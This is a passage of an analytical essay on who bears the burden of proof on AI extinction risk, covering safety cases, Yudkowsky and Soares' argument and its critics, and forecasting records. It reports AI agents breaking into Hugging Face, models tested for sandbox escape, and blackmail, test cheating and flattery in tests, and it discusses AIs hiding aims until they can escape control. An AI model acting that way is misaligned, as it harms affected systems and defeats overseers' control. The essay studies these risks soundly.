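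One objection Price considers is that NASA's engineers had objective probabilities, while AI researchers have only opinions. He replies that this is a difference of degree. Nobody had run large trials of the shuttle either, and people who manage risks often have to work with rough, disputed estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. But the difference is large, since the engineers could study 24 earlier flights, some of which had come back with damaged O-rings, while AI researchers have no earlier superintelligence to study.

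The other objection, which philosophers discuss under the name Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. Price calls this a reasonable point and says that any practical answer has to rely on expert judgment about which warnings are credible. But he says the objection isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities that experts claim are far from tiny. This reply works only if their estimates deserve some trust, so a critic who accepts the objection about objective probabilities will reject it too.

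Price concludes that the two sides of the debate face different standards, and that someone who wants to set the danger aside must be extremely confident. He suggests the risk of commercial aviation, which he puts at about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Even at that level, a machine with a one in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people would cause 800 deaths on average.

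Extreme confidence is also hard to justify. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that the argument behind a very low estimate may be wrong. Suppose a critic's argument implies that the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, and the chance of catastrophe would be 1 in 100 in that case, the overall chance is about 1 in 10,000. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. The same reasoning counts against people who are almost certain of doom, because their arguments may be flawed too.

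### When is a precaution worth taking?

Price's slogan tells people when to take a danger seriously, but it leaves out what they would have to give up and whether that would help. A short formula includes both. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster if nobody takes the precaution, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the fraction of that loss that the precaution removes, and *C* the cost of the precaution. On average the precaution saves *p* × *r* × *L*, so it is worth taking when

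*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *r* × *L* gives the probability above which it is worth taking:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*)

Suppose a flood would do $100 million of damage to a town, and a wall costing $1 million would prevent half of it. The threshold is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 2 per cent, so the town should build the wall if the chance of a flood during the wall's lifetime is 3 per cent.

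The answer changes if the wall is expensive or barely works.

| Cost of the wall | Damage it prevents | Build it if the chance of a flood is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | 50% | 2% |
| $20 million | 50% | 40% |
| $1 million | 2% | 50% |
| $20 million | 2% | Never worth building |

If the flood would do $10 billion of damage instead, the threshold for the first wall falls from 2 per cent to 0.02 per cent. This illustrates Price's principle. But a wall that wouldn't prevent any damage isn't worth building, however large the possible loss.

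For AI, *C* includes the benefits that a precaution delays. If slower research delays a cure for a disease, *C* includes the deaths in the meantime. The value of *r* could even be negative, for example if careful companies stopped and careless ones took the lead.

Much of the argument over slowing AI is about *C* and *r*. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's claim that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage (a small *C*) and might greatly improve safety (a large *r*). Someone who expects Chinese companies to ignore the slowdown and catch up can reject both claims without taking a position on the chance of catastrophe.

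Precautions with small downsides need less evidence to justify them, so they can make sense while the danger is still poorly understood. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) calls the key risks from AI "poorly understood and speculative". He warns that early rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress, but that moving too slowly could mean living with a high risk. He recommends that companies adopt rough commitments early and keep revising them, as they do with their products. For example, a company could promise to add particular safeguards if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability, which would require little of the company if the ability never appears.

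### Who has the burden for superintelligence?

One answer is that the burden of proof falls on the people who warn of a catastrophe, because they are making the claim. People can imagine endless disasters, and if engineers had to disprove every one first, nobody would build anything. Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* applied this standard to Jacob Coxon, observing that he produced no documents and named no specific harms or methods of attack. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, went further and called the fears "made up".

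Coxon was making a forecast, so he owes his listeners good reasons. Documents would be the right thing to demand if he had accused a company of a secret crime. Courts distinguish between producing enough evidence for a judge to consider a claim at all and persuading the jury that it is true. It seems fair to ask people who warn about superintelligence for enough evidence to justify an investigation, but it would be strange to demand proof before anyone investigates. Huang has a burden of proof too, because "made up" is also an assertion. His company sells chips to the AI industry, which is a reason to check what he says but not to think it false.

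A second answer puts the burden on anyone who wants to restrict other people. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1869 that the burden of proof lies with those who are against liberty. By this standard, someone who wants to ban the training of larger models needs much stronger evidence than someone who wants a study of them.

This leaves open how strong the evidence for a restriction must be. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports a dispute over a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the draft seemed to set an enormously high bar for the government to block an AI company's systems. A high bar protects a company from arbitrary officials, but the company holds most of the evidence that officials would need to meet that bar.

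The remaining answer is that developers must show that their systems are safe. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, says this is the rule for any other product. He wants developers to show that an AI system will be safe regardless of what it can do, what it learns, and where or how long people use it. He admits this is a very high standard, and compares it to proving that a pit bull is safe with everyone. At most, he hopes somebody will show "some non-zero probability of safe behavior".

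If Yampolskiy is right, no developer could ever meet the burden of proof, and imposing it would amount to a ban. Someone who wants a ban should argue for one openly. Drug regulators ask for less than he does. They approve medicines that harm some patients, as long as the benefits are large enough, and companies regularly meet that standard.

Aviation shows that a strict standard can be workable. Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told the Los Angeles Times that "we don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures". He suggested that AI companies should measure success as airlines do, by how long they have gone without a disaster.

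OpenAI accepted part of this burden in 2026. In August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts tasks and receives grades. It said it wanted "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models.

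### What a safety case has to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to industries where failures can kill people. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to identify what could go wrong, explain how it will prevent each accident or limit the damage, and give evidence that these measures work.

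*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release. Safety during development matters because a system can do damage before it is released, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

A developer has three main ways to argue that a system won't cause a catastrophe. The developer can show that the system isn't capable of causing one, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it wouldn't try. Lack of ability is the easiest to test, but a developer can't use that argument for a superintelligence. Showing that safeguards would work is harder, because people would have to contain something much cleverer than themselves. To show that the system wouldn't try, the developer would need to know its aims, and good behaviour during tests may not reveal them.

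OpenAI's guidelines for training AI cover alignment, containment and monitoring. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's article for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, describes how the company would review a safety case. A member of another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to the head of safety, the chief scientist, and either the head of research or a vice-president. Any of them can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge an urgent alarm in time, the run stops automatically.

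OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and was requiring a safety review before a model moved to its next stage. The company was also asking its strongest models to try to escape from the isolated systems in which it trains them. A failed escape is useful evidence about containment, at least for models of that strength, but it is weaker evidence about containing a much stronger future model.

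The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of a model, inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases, and that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thinks that even if OpenAI did everything on its list, the result would not count as a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He still considers it far better than what companies were doing before.

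A more basic weakness is that OpenAI would be judging its own case. A drug company submits its evidence to a regulator that can refuse approval, but at OpenAI the company's own executives hold the veto. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* describes a separate OpenAI proposal for international standards, which the company said would not automatically create licensing or approval requirements.

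A 2006 accident gives some reason to worry about this. A Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review found that the people who wrote it had assumed all along that the aircraft was safe, because Nimrods had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that caused the fire. OpenAI's written dissent is a sensible defence against such complacency, though a colleague who depends on the same employer may not press an objection as hard as an outsider would.

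Companies can also drop a burden of proof they have imposed on themselves. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company policies in 2025, quotes one developer's promise to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Mowshowitz reports Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's revised 2026 policy abandoned a commitment to slow down or stop if the company couldn't provide enough assurance about the risks.

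On 30 November OpenAI proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass certain levels of capability. The rule's value would depend heavily on who decides whether safeguards are sufficient.

### Does whoever picks the default win the argument?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "burden tennis" for disputes in which each side keeps telling the other to prove its case. When the evidence is inconclusive, the side without the burden wins. For example, Evan Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic has no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. That is nearly enough to settle the matter against developers if they must prove safety, but not if critics must prove danger, because having no plan doesn't show that a catastrophe will follow.

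People can also disagree about what the default is. Mowshowitz reports that Sean Heelan, a security researcher, complained that OpenAI assumes its training must go ahead and then tries to minimise the incidents. Heelan thinks OpenAI should train only if it can first guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems. If a good guarantee is hard to combine with good training, he says, that is the company's problem. Mowshowitz partly disagrees. He would accept some risk of damage if OpenAI could and did pay for it, but not if the damage might be unlimited.

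Where they can, people would do better to state probabilities and costs than to argue about who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and a worried colleague puts it at 10 per cent. Both should support a precaution that is worth taking if the chance is above 0.05 per cent, and both should oppose one that is worth taking only if the chance is above 30 per cent. They need to argue only about precautions with thresholds between their two estimates, such as 1 per cent, and they might find that they agree about most of what to do.

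The sceptic and the colleague still have to defend their estimates, and they may disagree about the size of the loss, especially if only one of them counts future generations. The formula also leaves out who agreed to the risk. If an AI company risks everyone's lives, most people will never have consented, and many may gain little if things go well.

Courts don't decide by probability alone. Suppose 95 out of 100 prisoners took part in a riot, and nobody knows which five stayed in their cells. Each prisoner is 95 per cent likely to be guilty, which is above the threshold implied by Blackstone's ratio, but no decent court would convict all 100.

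Somebody still has to produce the evidence, and an AI developer can usually investigate a danger more easily than anyone else because it has the model, the training records and the staff who understand them. It has much more reason to investigate if it can't go ahead without the results. The company that sold the elixir in 1937 could have discovered that the solvent was poisonous by testing it on a few animals, but the law let the company sell the medicine without such tests.

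## Can the claims about superintelligence be tested?

Nobody can test a superintelligence in advance, the way the elixir's makers could have tested their solvent, because none exists. If the warnings are right, the first test might also kill the people waiting for the result. Many critics conclude that the warnings have no place in science because no test could ever provide evidence for or against them.

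A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. In the 1930s the philosopher Karl Popper proposed falsifiability as what separates science from everything else. He admired Einstein's theory of gravity because it made a risky prediction, that the Sun bends passing starlight about twice as much as Newton's theory suggests. The astronomers who measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919 could have found that it didn't. Popper thought much less of the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Adler's theory could explain both a man who drowns a child (he needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime) and a man who dies saving one (he needs to prove that he dares to attempt a rescue), so observing either man could not test it.

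### Predictions about a single event

The claim in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is falsifiable by Popper's rule. If somebody builds a superintelligence and people are still flourishing a century later, Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong. The practical difficulty is that the only direct test is to build a superintelligence, and if the claim is true, nobody would survive to record the result.

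Milder warnings are harder to refute. Suppose one person gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction by 2036 and another gives 0.1 per cent. The first gives humanity a 90 per cent chance of surviving until then and the second gives it 99.9 per cent, so ten years of survival would barely favour the second view. A warning with no date can never be proved wrong, because the disaster could still be a few years away. The claim that "AI will never endanger humanity" is also hard to test, because the decisive evidence against it would be the catastrophe itself.

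But people accept some predictions that nobody will ever check. Astronomers say that in about five billion years the Sun will swell into a red giant and scorch the Earth. They are confident because the same theory has passed many tests on other stars, which they can see at every stage of the process. A theory of dangerous AI could earn trust in the same way if it made correct predictions about the weaker systems that come first.

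Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research organisation RAND, doubts that forecasts of extinction have this kind of support. He calls them "prophecies", according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), and says that every one involves "critical untestable assumptions" about how events would lead to extinction. Yet he and his colleagues had examined what three possible routes to extinction would require: nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that any attempt would face significant constraints and need human help, though they could not rule extinction out. Researchers can therefore check parts of an extinction scenario before it happens.

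### What Yudkowsky and Soares argue

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares runs it. Their argument begins with gradient descent, the procedure used to train modern AI. It adjusts billions of numbers inside a system, a little at a time, in whichever direction improves the system's score. Engineers can read the numbers but mostly can't explain why those numbers make the system act as it does.

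Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more surviving children, and a taste for sugar and fat helped them do that. The taste later led people to ice cream, which would have been hard to predict from a study of early humans. In the same way, they say, training will give an AI preferences that only loosely match whatever its makers rewarded, and the mismatch will matter more as the AI gains new options. They think a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". A machine much more capable than people would pursue those preferences anyway, they argue, and everyone would die as a side effect.

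Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers can't make superintelligence safe by improving it after accidents, as they do with other technologies that start out dangerous. They base this on a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals, and "after", when an AI that tried to kill everyone would succeed. They write that "ideas and theories can only be tested before the gap", but have to work after it, on the first try. They conclude that countries should agree to stop anyone from building an AI that powerful.

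### The Mechanize essay

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the fullest case that nobody can test this argument. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they have a stake in the answer. They begin by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world.

They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that already has evidence behind it, not for a hostile superintelligence, which they agree would be an unreasonable demand. They write that a theory with "no testable predictions about earlier systems" is "functionally unfalsifiable". When they looked for evidence in the book's main chapter on misalignment, they found an 800-word conversation between two aliens and a longer story about an invented AI company. Their demand for evidence is fair, and astronomers meet it in the case of the Sun.

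A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay appeared, objected to the insistence that only empirical evidence should count. That would be a good reply to critics who refused to consider arguments, but Barnett and colleagues do consider the book's main argument, and they think its comparison with evolution fails.

Their reason is that evolution works only on genes, which hold far less information than a brain and none of what an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent directly adjusts every connection in a neural network. Barnett and colleagues think gradient descent is closer to learning than to evolution, and learning is fairly predictable. For example, a child who grows up in a culture where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will probably come to think so too.

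This weakens the comparison, but medieval Christians grew up with exactly that belief about interest, and their merchants still invented elaborate contracts to get round it. S.K., who commented on the essay line by line on the forum LessWrong, gives extramarital sex as another case of people not doing what their culture taught them. Upbringing predicts what people say is wrong better than it predicts what they do when they would gain by breaking the rule, and with a powerful machine, its behaviour is what matters.

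### Alien drives and human drives

Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence in an online appendix. They list six kinds of bad behaviour in existing systems, including blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks, extreme flattery, and an episode in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". They say the list is just what their theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that every item on it is distinctly human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Grok named itself after a person. They think the list better fits a theory of "human drives", in which systems trained on human writing pick up human vices.

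Choosing between the two theories requires behaviour that is likely under one and unlikely under the other. Blackmail doesn't help much, because a machine with almost any goal might use it to avoid being switched off, and so might a machine that imitates people. S.K. suggests a stranger example, in which OpenAI's model GPT-4o developed a persona that was obsessed with spirals and had users post messages about it on Reddit. This is closer to the right kind of evidence, since hardly anyone would have predicted it. But the internet is full of mystical writing, so a defender of the human-drives theory could probably explain the spirals too.

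The argument about labels also matters less than either side suggests. S.K. points out that if AI systems had ordinary human drives, aligning them could be as hard as preventing the Germans from embracing Nazism. Barnett and colleagues had already argued that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares apparently would, should accept machines that are morally similar to humans. That may be right, but people restrain each other partly because no individual is much stronger than everyone else. S.K. adds that many copies of an AI might be able to wipe out humanity and rebuild civilisation, which a single superhuman person could not do alone.

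### Does every observation fit?

Barnett and colleagues say that the millions of people who use AI every day rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. They think Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would most naturally predict such plots. Yudkowsky and Soares call friendly behaviour weak evidence, because companies train chatbots to seem friendly, and machines with many different goals could behave that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

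Bringing cookies to the office isn't a sign that a coworker is planning murder, and this comparison is a good answer to anyone who treats a chatbot's friendliness as a sign of murderous intent. But most office workers bring cookies without a manager scoring them on how generous they seem. A chatbot is more like a salesman on commission, whose charm is weak evidence of what he thinks of a customer. Its friendliness is therefore no reason to trust it or to suspect it of murderous intent.

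A single case of bad behaviour can fairly count for more than a single case of good behaviour if bad behaviour would be rare whether or not the theory is true. Suppose the alien-drives theory predicts that a system will plot in 2 per cent of tests, and a rival theory predicts 1 per cent. One plot doubles the odds in favour of alien drives, while one clean test lowers them by only about 1 per cent. But 100 clean tests in a row would cut the odds by almost two-thirds if the tests were independent. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that they are not independent, because the same training produced the good behaviour each time. In that case the clean tests would be weaker evidence against the theory, but they would still count.

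S.K. argues instead that we see no plots because no existing system could take over the world or survive without people, so a plot would gain it nothing. This is plausible, and it yields a prediction. If systems behave well only because misbehaving wouldn't work, they should behave worse as their chances of success improve, or when nobody appears to be watching. Researchers can look for both in today's systems.

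Barnett and colleagues' complaint about past predictions is harder to answer. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to predict language models, or that such capable systems would be so easy to make friendly, and then insisted that their theory had fitted the facts all along. Revising a theory after a surprise isn't always cheating. Le Verrier kept Newton's laws by adding an unseen planet, and calculated where the Berlin observatory should look for it. A revision would be damaging if it predicted nothing new. So before anyone builds the next generation of systems, defenders of the theory ought to say what they expect those systems to do.

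Barnett and colleagues are also inconsistent. They call the theory unfalsifiable, but they also say that it predicts plots nobody sees and that the six examples support "the opposite conclusion". If that is right, the theory made testable predictions that turned out wrong. They may really be making a different and serious criticism, that the theory was once clear enough to be wrong and has since become vague.

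They end by comparing the book to theology because, they say, Yudkowsky and Soares build elaborate theories about ultrapowerful beings that don't exist, support them with parables and abstract reasoning, and arrive at a final judgment in which humanity either succeeds completely or dies. Pinker had made a similar complaint in a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), calling such discussions "unmoored" from biology, psychology and the history of technology.

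This describes the book's style fairly accurately, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is false. In 1783 the English clergyman John Michell reasoned from Newton's laws that a star could be so massive that its own light would never escape, and nobody could look for such an object for well over a century. But Michell calculated how large the star would have to be and suggested that astronomers might detect it by its pull on its neighbours, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares give their readers much less to check.

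### Is there a gap between before and after?

The most important disagreement is about whether people can learn to control a superintelligence by practising on weaker machines. Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between a machine that is too weak to resist and one that can kill everyone. They give Microsoft as an example of something in between, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't take over the world. They say AI systems will pass through that middle range, where engineers will find and fix faults. They add that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and corrected it, without finding a general solution to alignment.

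Yudkowsky and Soares deny that slow AI progress would help. They compare it to enslaving young dragons, which will one day be big enough to "look at each other and nod and then roast you", however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer. They are right that an invented animal isn't evidence about AI.

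A more ordinary case shows what each side gets right. A shop owner hires a cashier and trusts him with £50, then £500, then £5,000. If the cashier is dishonest and impatient, he will steal early, and the owner will find out after losing only a little money. If he is dishonest but patient, he will steal nothing until he can empty the safe and disappear. Raising the sums gradually is sensible and catches many thieves, but a perfect record at £5,000 is weaker evidence than the owner would like of what the cashier will do with £5 million.

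The cashier example also leads to a prediction. AI systems vary, so if dangerous aims are common, some systems should misjudge their chances and make clumsy attempts to escape control before any system succeeds. A long run of increasingly capable systems with no such attempts would count against Yudkowsky and Soares, unless the systems had become good at waiting remarkably early. If clumsy attempts do occur, the important question is whether engineers can correct the cause or can only teach the next system to be more careful.

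### Checkpoints

In *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema*, the AI researchers Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar argued that an AI could not wipe out humanity overnight. It would first have to pass a series of checkpoints, and at each one people would have a chance to notice the danger and step in.

The clearest checkpoint is physical independence. A machine that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity and have nobody to replace its broken chips. To survive without people, it would need robots that could run mines, power stations and chip factories, and repair each other. Nobody could build all that in secret. If the checkpoints are real, they also make the warning much easier to test, because the people giving it can say which checkpoint they expect next and roughly when.

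Torben Swoboda and colleagues analysed this argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). Checkpoints help only if people recognise them when they reach them and act before it is too late.

A checkpoint may be hard to recognise because it could look like good news. If robots learn to run a chip factory, the headlines will probably be about profits, and the owners will order more robots. A machine might not need independence if it could persuade or pay enough people to work for it. A machine would pass some checkpoints, such as gaining the ability to hide what it is doing, without anyone noticing.

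Even an obvious warning may not lead to action. In January 2020 the Chinese authorities sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, because of a new virus, yet many governments elsewhere did little until March. AI companies have an extra reason to wait, since a company that stops at a checkpoint may be overtaken by one that doesn't. And the more hospitals, banks and armies come to rely on AI, the more harm switching it off would do.

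These are reasons to choose the checkpoints in advance and decide what will happen at each. A company that promises to stop "if things look dangerous" can decide later that they don't. Outsiders can check a more specific commitment, such as "We will stop if a model copies itself to an outside computer during testing."

### Whose predictions have come true?

People can also judge the two sides by their past predictions. Pinker and Scott Alexander argued about this in the autumn of 2026. On 20 September Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), because he considered debates with an audience vote a spectator sport. He said he shared Alexander's respect for bets but thought they should be about "verifiable predictions".

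Alexander answered with his own open letter, listing predictions that he says Pinker got wrong. He says that Pinker began doubting in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would become much more intelligent. In 2022 the two joined a long argument about whether larger language models would stop making silly mistakes. GPT-3 couldn't reliably work out how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. Aaronson writes in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker and several others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Alexander predicted that later models would stop making such mistakes, and they did. In 2023, when chatbots still had trouble working out whether someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, Pinker wrote of AI, "I doubt it will improve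 exponentially".

That last remark is hard to test because Pinker didn't say what he would measure. But the Chinese site IT之家 reports that he admitted he had underestimated how capable language models would become and hadn't expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. He called it ironic that many of the people driving the race to release them come from the group that had always warned about the danger.

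Pinker still calls most extinction scenarios "preposterous", including the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and turns human bodies into raw material. He thinks such scenarios rest on confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate, and on assuming that a machine would pursue a single goal and ignore everything else. He also argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. The risks he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and badly controlled AI agents, and his remedies are careful engineering, independent oversight and human control.

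Alexander's list should lower our confidence in Pinker's views about what AI will be unable to do, but it has much less bearing on what a very capable AI would want. Someone could have been wrong about the abilities of every model since GPT-2 and still be right that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate.

Other sceptics have revised their views. In 2023 the economist Noah Smith argued that language models couldn't threaten humanity because they could only talk to people. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, on his blog Noahpinion, he says this was probably right about the models of early 2023, but he has since become much more worried about catastrophe. Because he had stated his premise clearly, he and his readers could see when it stopped being true.

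Some of the people who warn about superintelligence have made predictions that failed. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, collected some of Yudkowsky's in 2022. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and probably destroy humanity. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals are still short of radiologists. Other predictions, however, have been credited as accurate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, wrote a forecast in 2021 called *What 2026 Looks Like*. The AI Futures Project credits it with foreseeing the rise of chatbots, training runs costing $100 million and American limits on the export of AI chips. Kokotajlo founded the project, so its assessment is not independent, but anyone can check it against the published forecast.

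The next forecast to be tested is *AI 2027*. In his essay of 23 November, Pinker pointed out that 2027 was about six weeks away and was the forecast's "modal" year, meaning the single most likely one, though the median estimates were somewhat later. If the modal year passes without the predicted event, that may be only weak evidence against the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gave 2027 a 20 per cent chance and a sceptic gave it 1 per cent. If the event doesn't happen that year, the odds shift towards the sceptic by a factor of only about 1.2. Several such years in a row would be stronger evidence.

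Some officials say events have already proved the claims wrong. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes David Sacks, an investor who became the Trump administration's AI adviser, as saying that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea that human-level AI is imminent "effectively proven wrong". They may have been right about the most aggressive timetables, but slow progress can refute only claims about speed, not predictions about what a superintelligent machine would do once it existed. Anyone who thinks events have disproved the warnings also can't complain that they are untestable.

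Bets can force people to be precise, but nobody would be left to pay the winner of a bet on extinction. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky solved this by having Caplan pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. Leaving aside interest, the bet is a good deal for Yudkowsky only if he thinks AI has more than a 50 per cent chance of ending the world by then. But he might be willing to lose $100 for the publicity, so the bet reveals less about what he believes than a bet of his life savings would.

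### Past predictions of the end of the world

Many people doubt warnings about superintelligence because so many earlier warnings of catastrophe were wrong. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming among the things people expected to destroy civilisation, and observes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". If people believe in technological doom whatever the technology, the popularity of that belief is weak evidence about AI. But the essay grants that each prediction needs to be judged on its own reasoning.

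Such fears are also older than modern technology. Schliesser (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, traces scientific versions of them back to the Stoics, who thought worlds regularly ended. After Newton published his laws of motion, astronomers worried that the planets might not stay in their orbits. They had no good reason to dismiss this fear until they had done the calculations, and their attempts at these calculations led to important advances in mathematics and astronomy.

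Critics sometimes say a prediction failed when nobody had made it. The Hinternet's *On Doomerism* recalls a message that the climate activist Greta Thunberg shared in 2018. Many people took it to mean that humanity had until 2023 to solve the climate problem, and in 2023 her opponents pointed out that humanity was still here. But the deadline for preventing a disaster can pass years before the disaster happens. A doctor who tells a patient "you have five years to stop smoking" isn't wrong if the patient is still alive in the sixth year.

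Even a very long record of false alarms doesn't bring the chance of a catastrophe close to zero. Laplace's rule illustrates this. If something has never happened in *n* attempts, the rule gives the next attempt a chance of 1 in *n* + 2. If people have predicted the end of the world 200 times, the next prediction therefore has a chance of 1 in 202, or about 0.5 per cent. That figure isn't a serious estimate of the risk from superintelligence, because prophecies based on comets or scripture have little in common with a forecast about machines. The blogger zachfreitasgroff (2018) made the same point about false alarms in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, arguing that past mistakes can't justify dismissing every such worry.

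The record itself is also biased, because if a prediction of extinction had ever come true, nobody would be here to add it to the list. If 1,000 inhabited planets each went through ten dangers, with a 20 per cent chance of extinction every time, about 107 would survive all ten. People on every surviving planet could truthfully say that all ten predictions of extinction had been wrong, and some would conclude that they didn't need to worry about the eleventh.

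This reply is weaker than it first appears. If the dangers had been imaginary, all 1,000 planets would have survived instead of 107, so survival arguably favours the harmless explanation by about nine to one. Philosophers disagree about whether people may count their own survival as evidence in this way. But survivors usually have other evidence too, because real dangers tend to cause near misses and smaller disasters. Most religious prophecies of doom came with no near misses, whereas the Cold War had several, which is a good reason to think that the fear of nuclear war was never silly.

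### What to look for

In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two long-standing critics of environmental doom object to arguments over p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and recommend examining the actual pathways to disaster. That is a more useful lesson from the record than general disbelief. Two other sceptics, Narayanan and Kapoor, predict in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They say they have tried to make predictions that can test whether AI is behaving like a normal technology.

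The table lists some observations that people could make before anyone builds a superintelligence. None would be decisive, but each should be more likely if one side is right than if the other is.

| What to watch | Favours those who warn | Favours the sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control of stronger systems | Methods that worked on weaker systems suddenly fail | The same methods keep working through several large jumps in ability |
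| Behaviour when a system thinks nobody is watching | It gets worse as systems become more capable | It stays the same as in open tests |
| Faults that engineers have corrected | They come back in forms that are harder to detect | They stay away in later systems |
| Aims that researchers find inside a system | Stable aims that nobody trained and few people share | Aims that closely match the training |
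| Dependence on people | AI soon runs research, factories and power supplies with little human labour | AI spreads slowly and needs people for decades |
| Response to checkpoints | Companies pass agreed warning signs without stopping | Companies stop and fix the problem before going on |

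## What evidence is there so far?

Researchers can already look for several of the signs in that table, and in 2026 they found some. They know much more about what AI systems can do than about whether people could permanently lose control of them.

### How capable are today's systems?

METR, a nonprofit, rates AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can finish, measured by the time a human expert would need. A system has a 50 per cent time horizon of five hours if it succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take an expert five hours.

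In mid-January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was five hours. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted then that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

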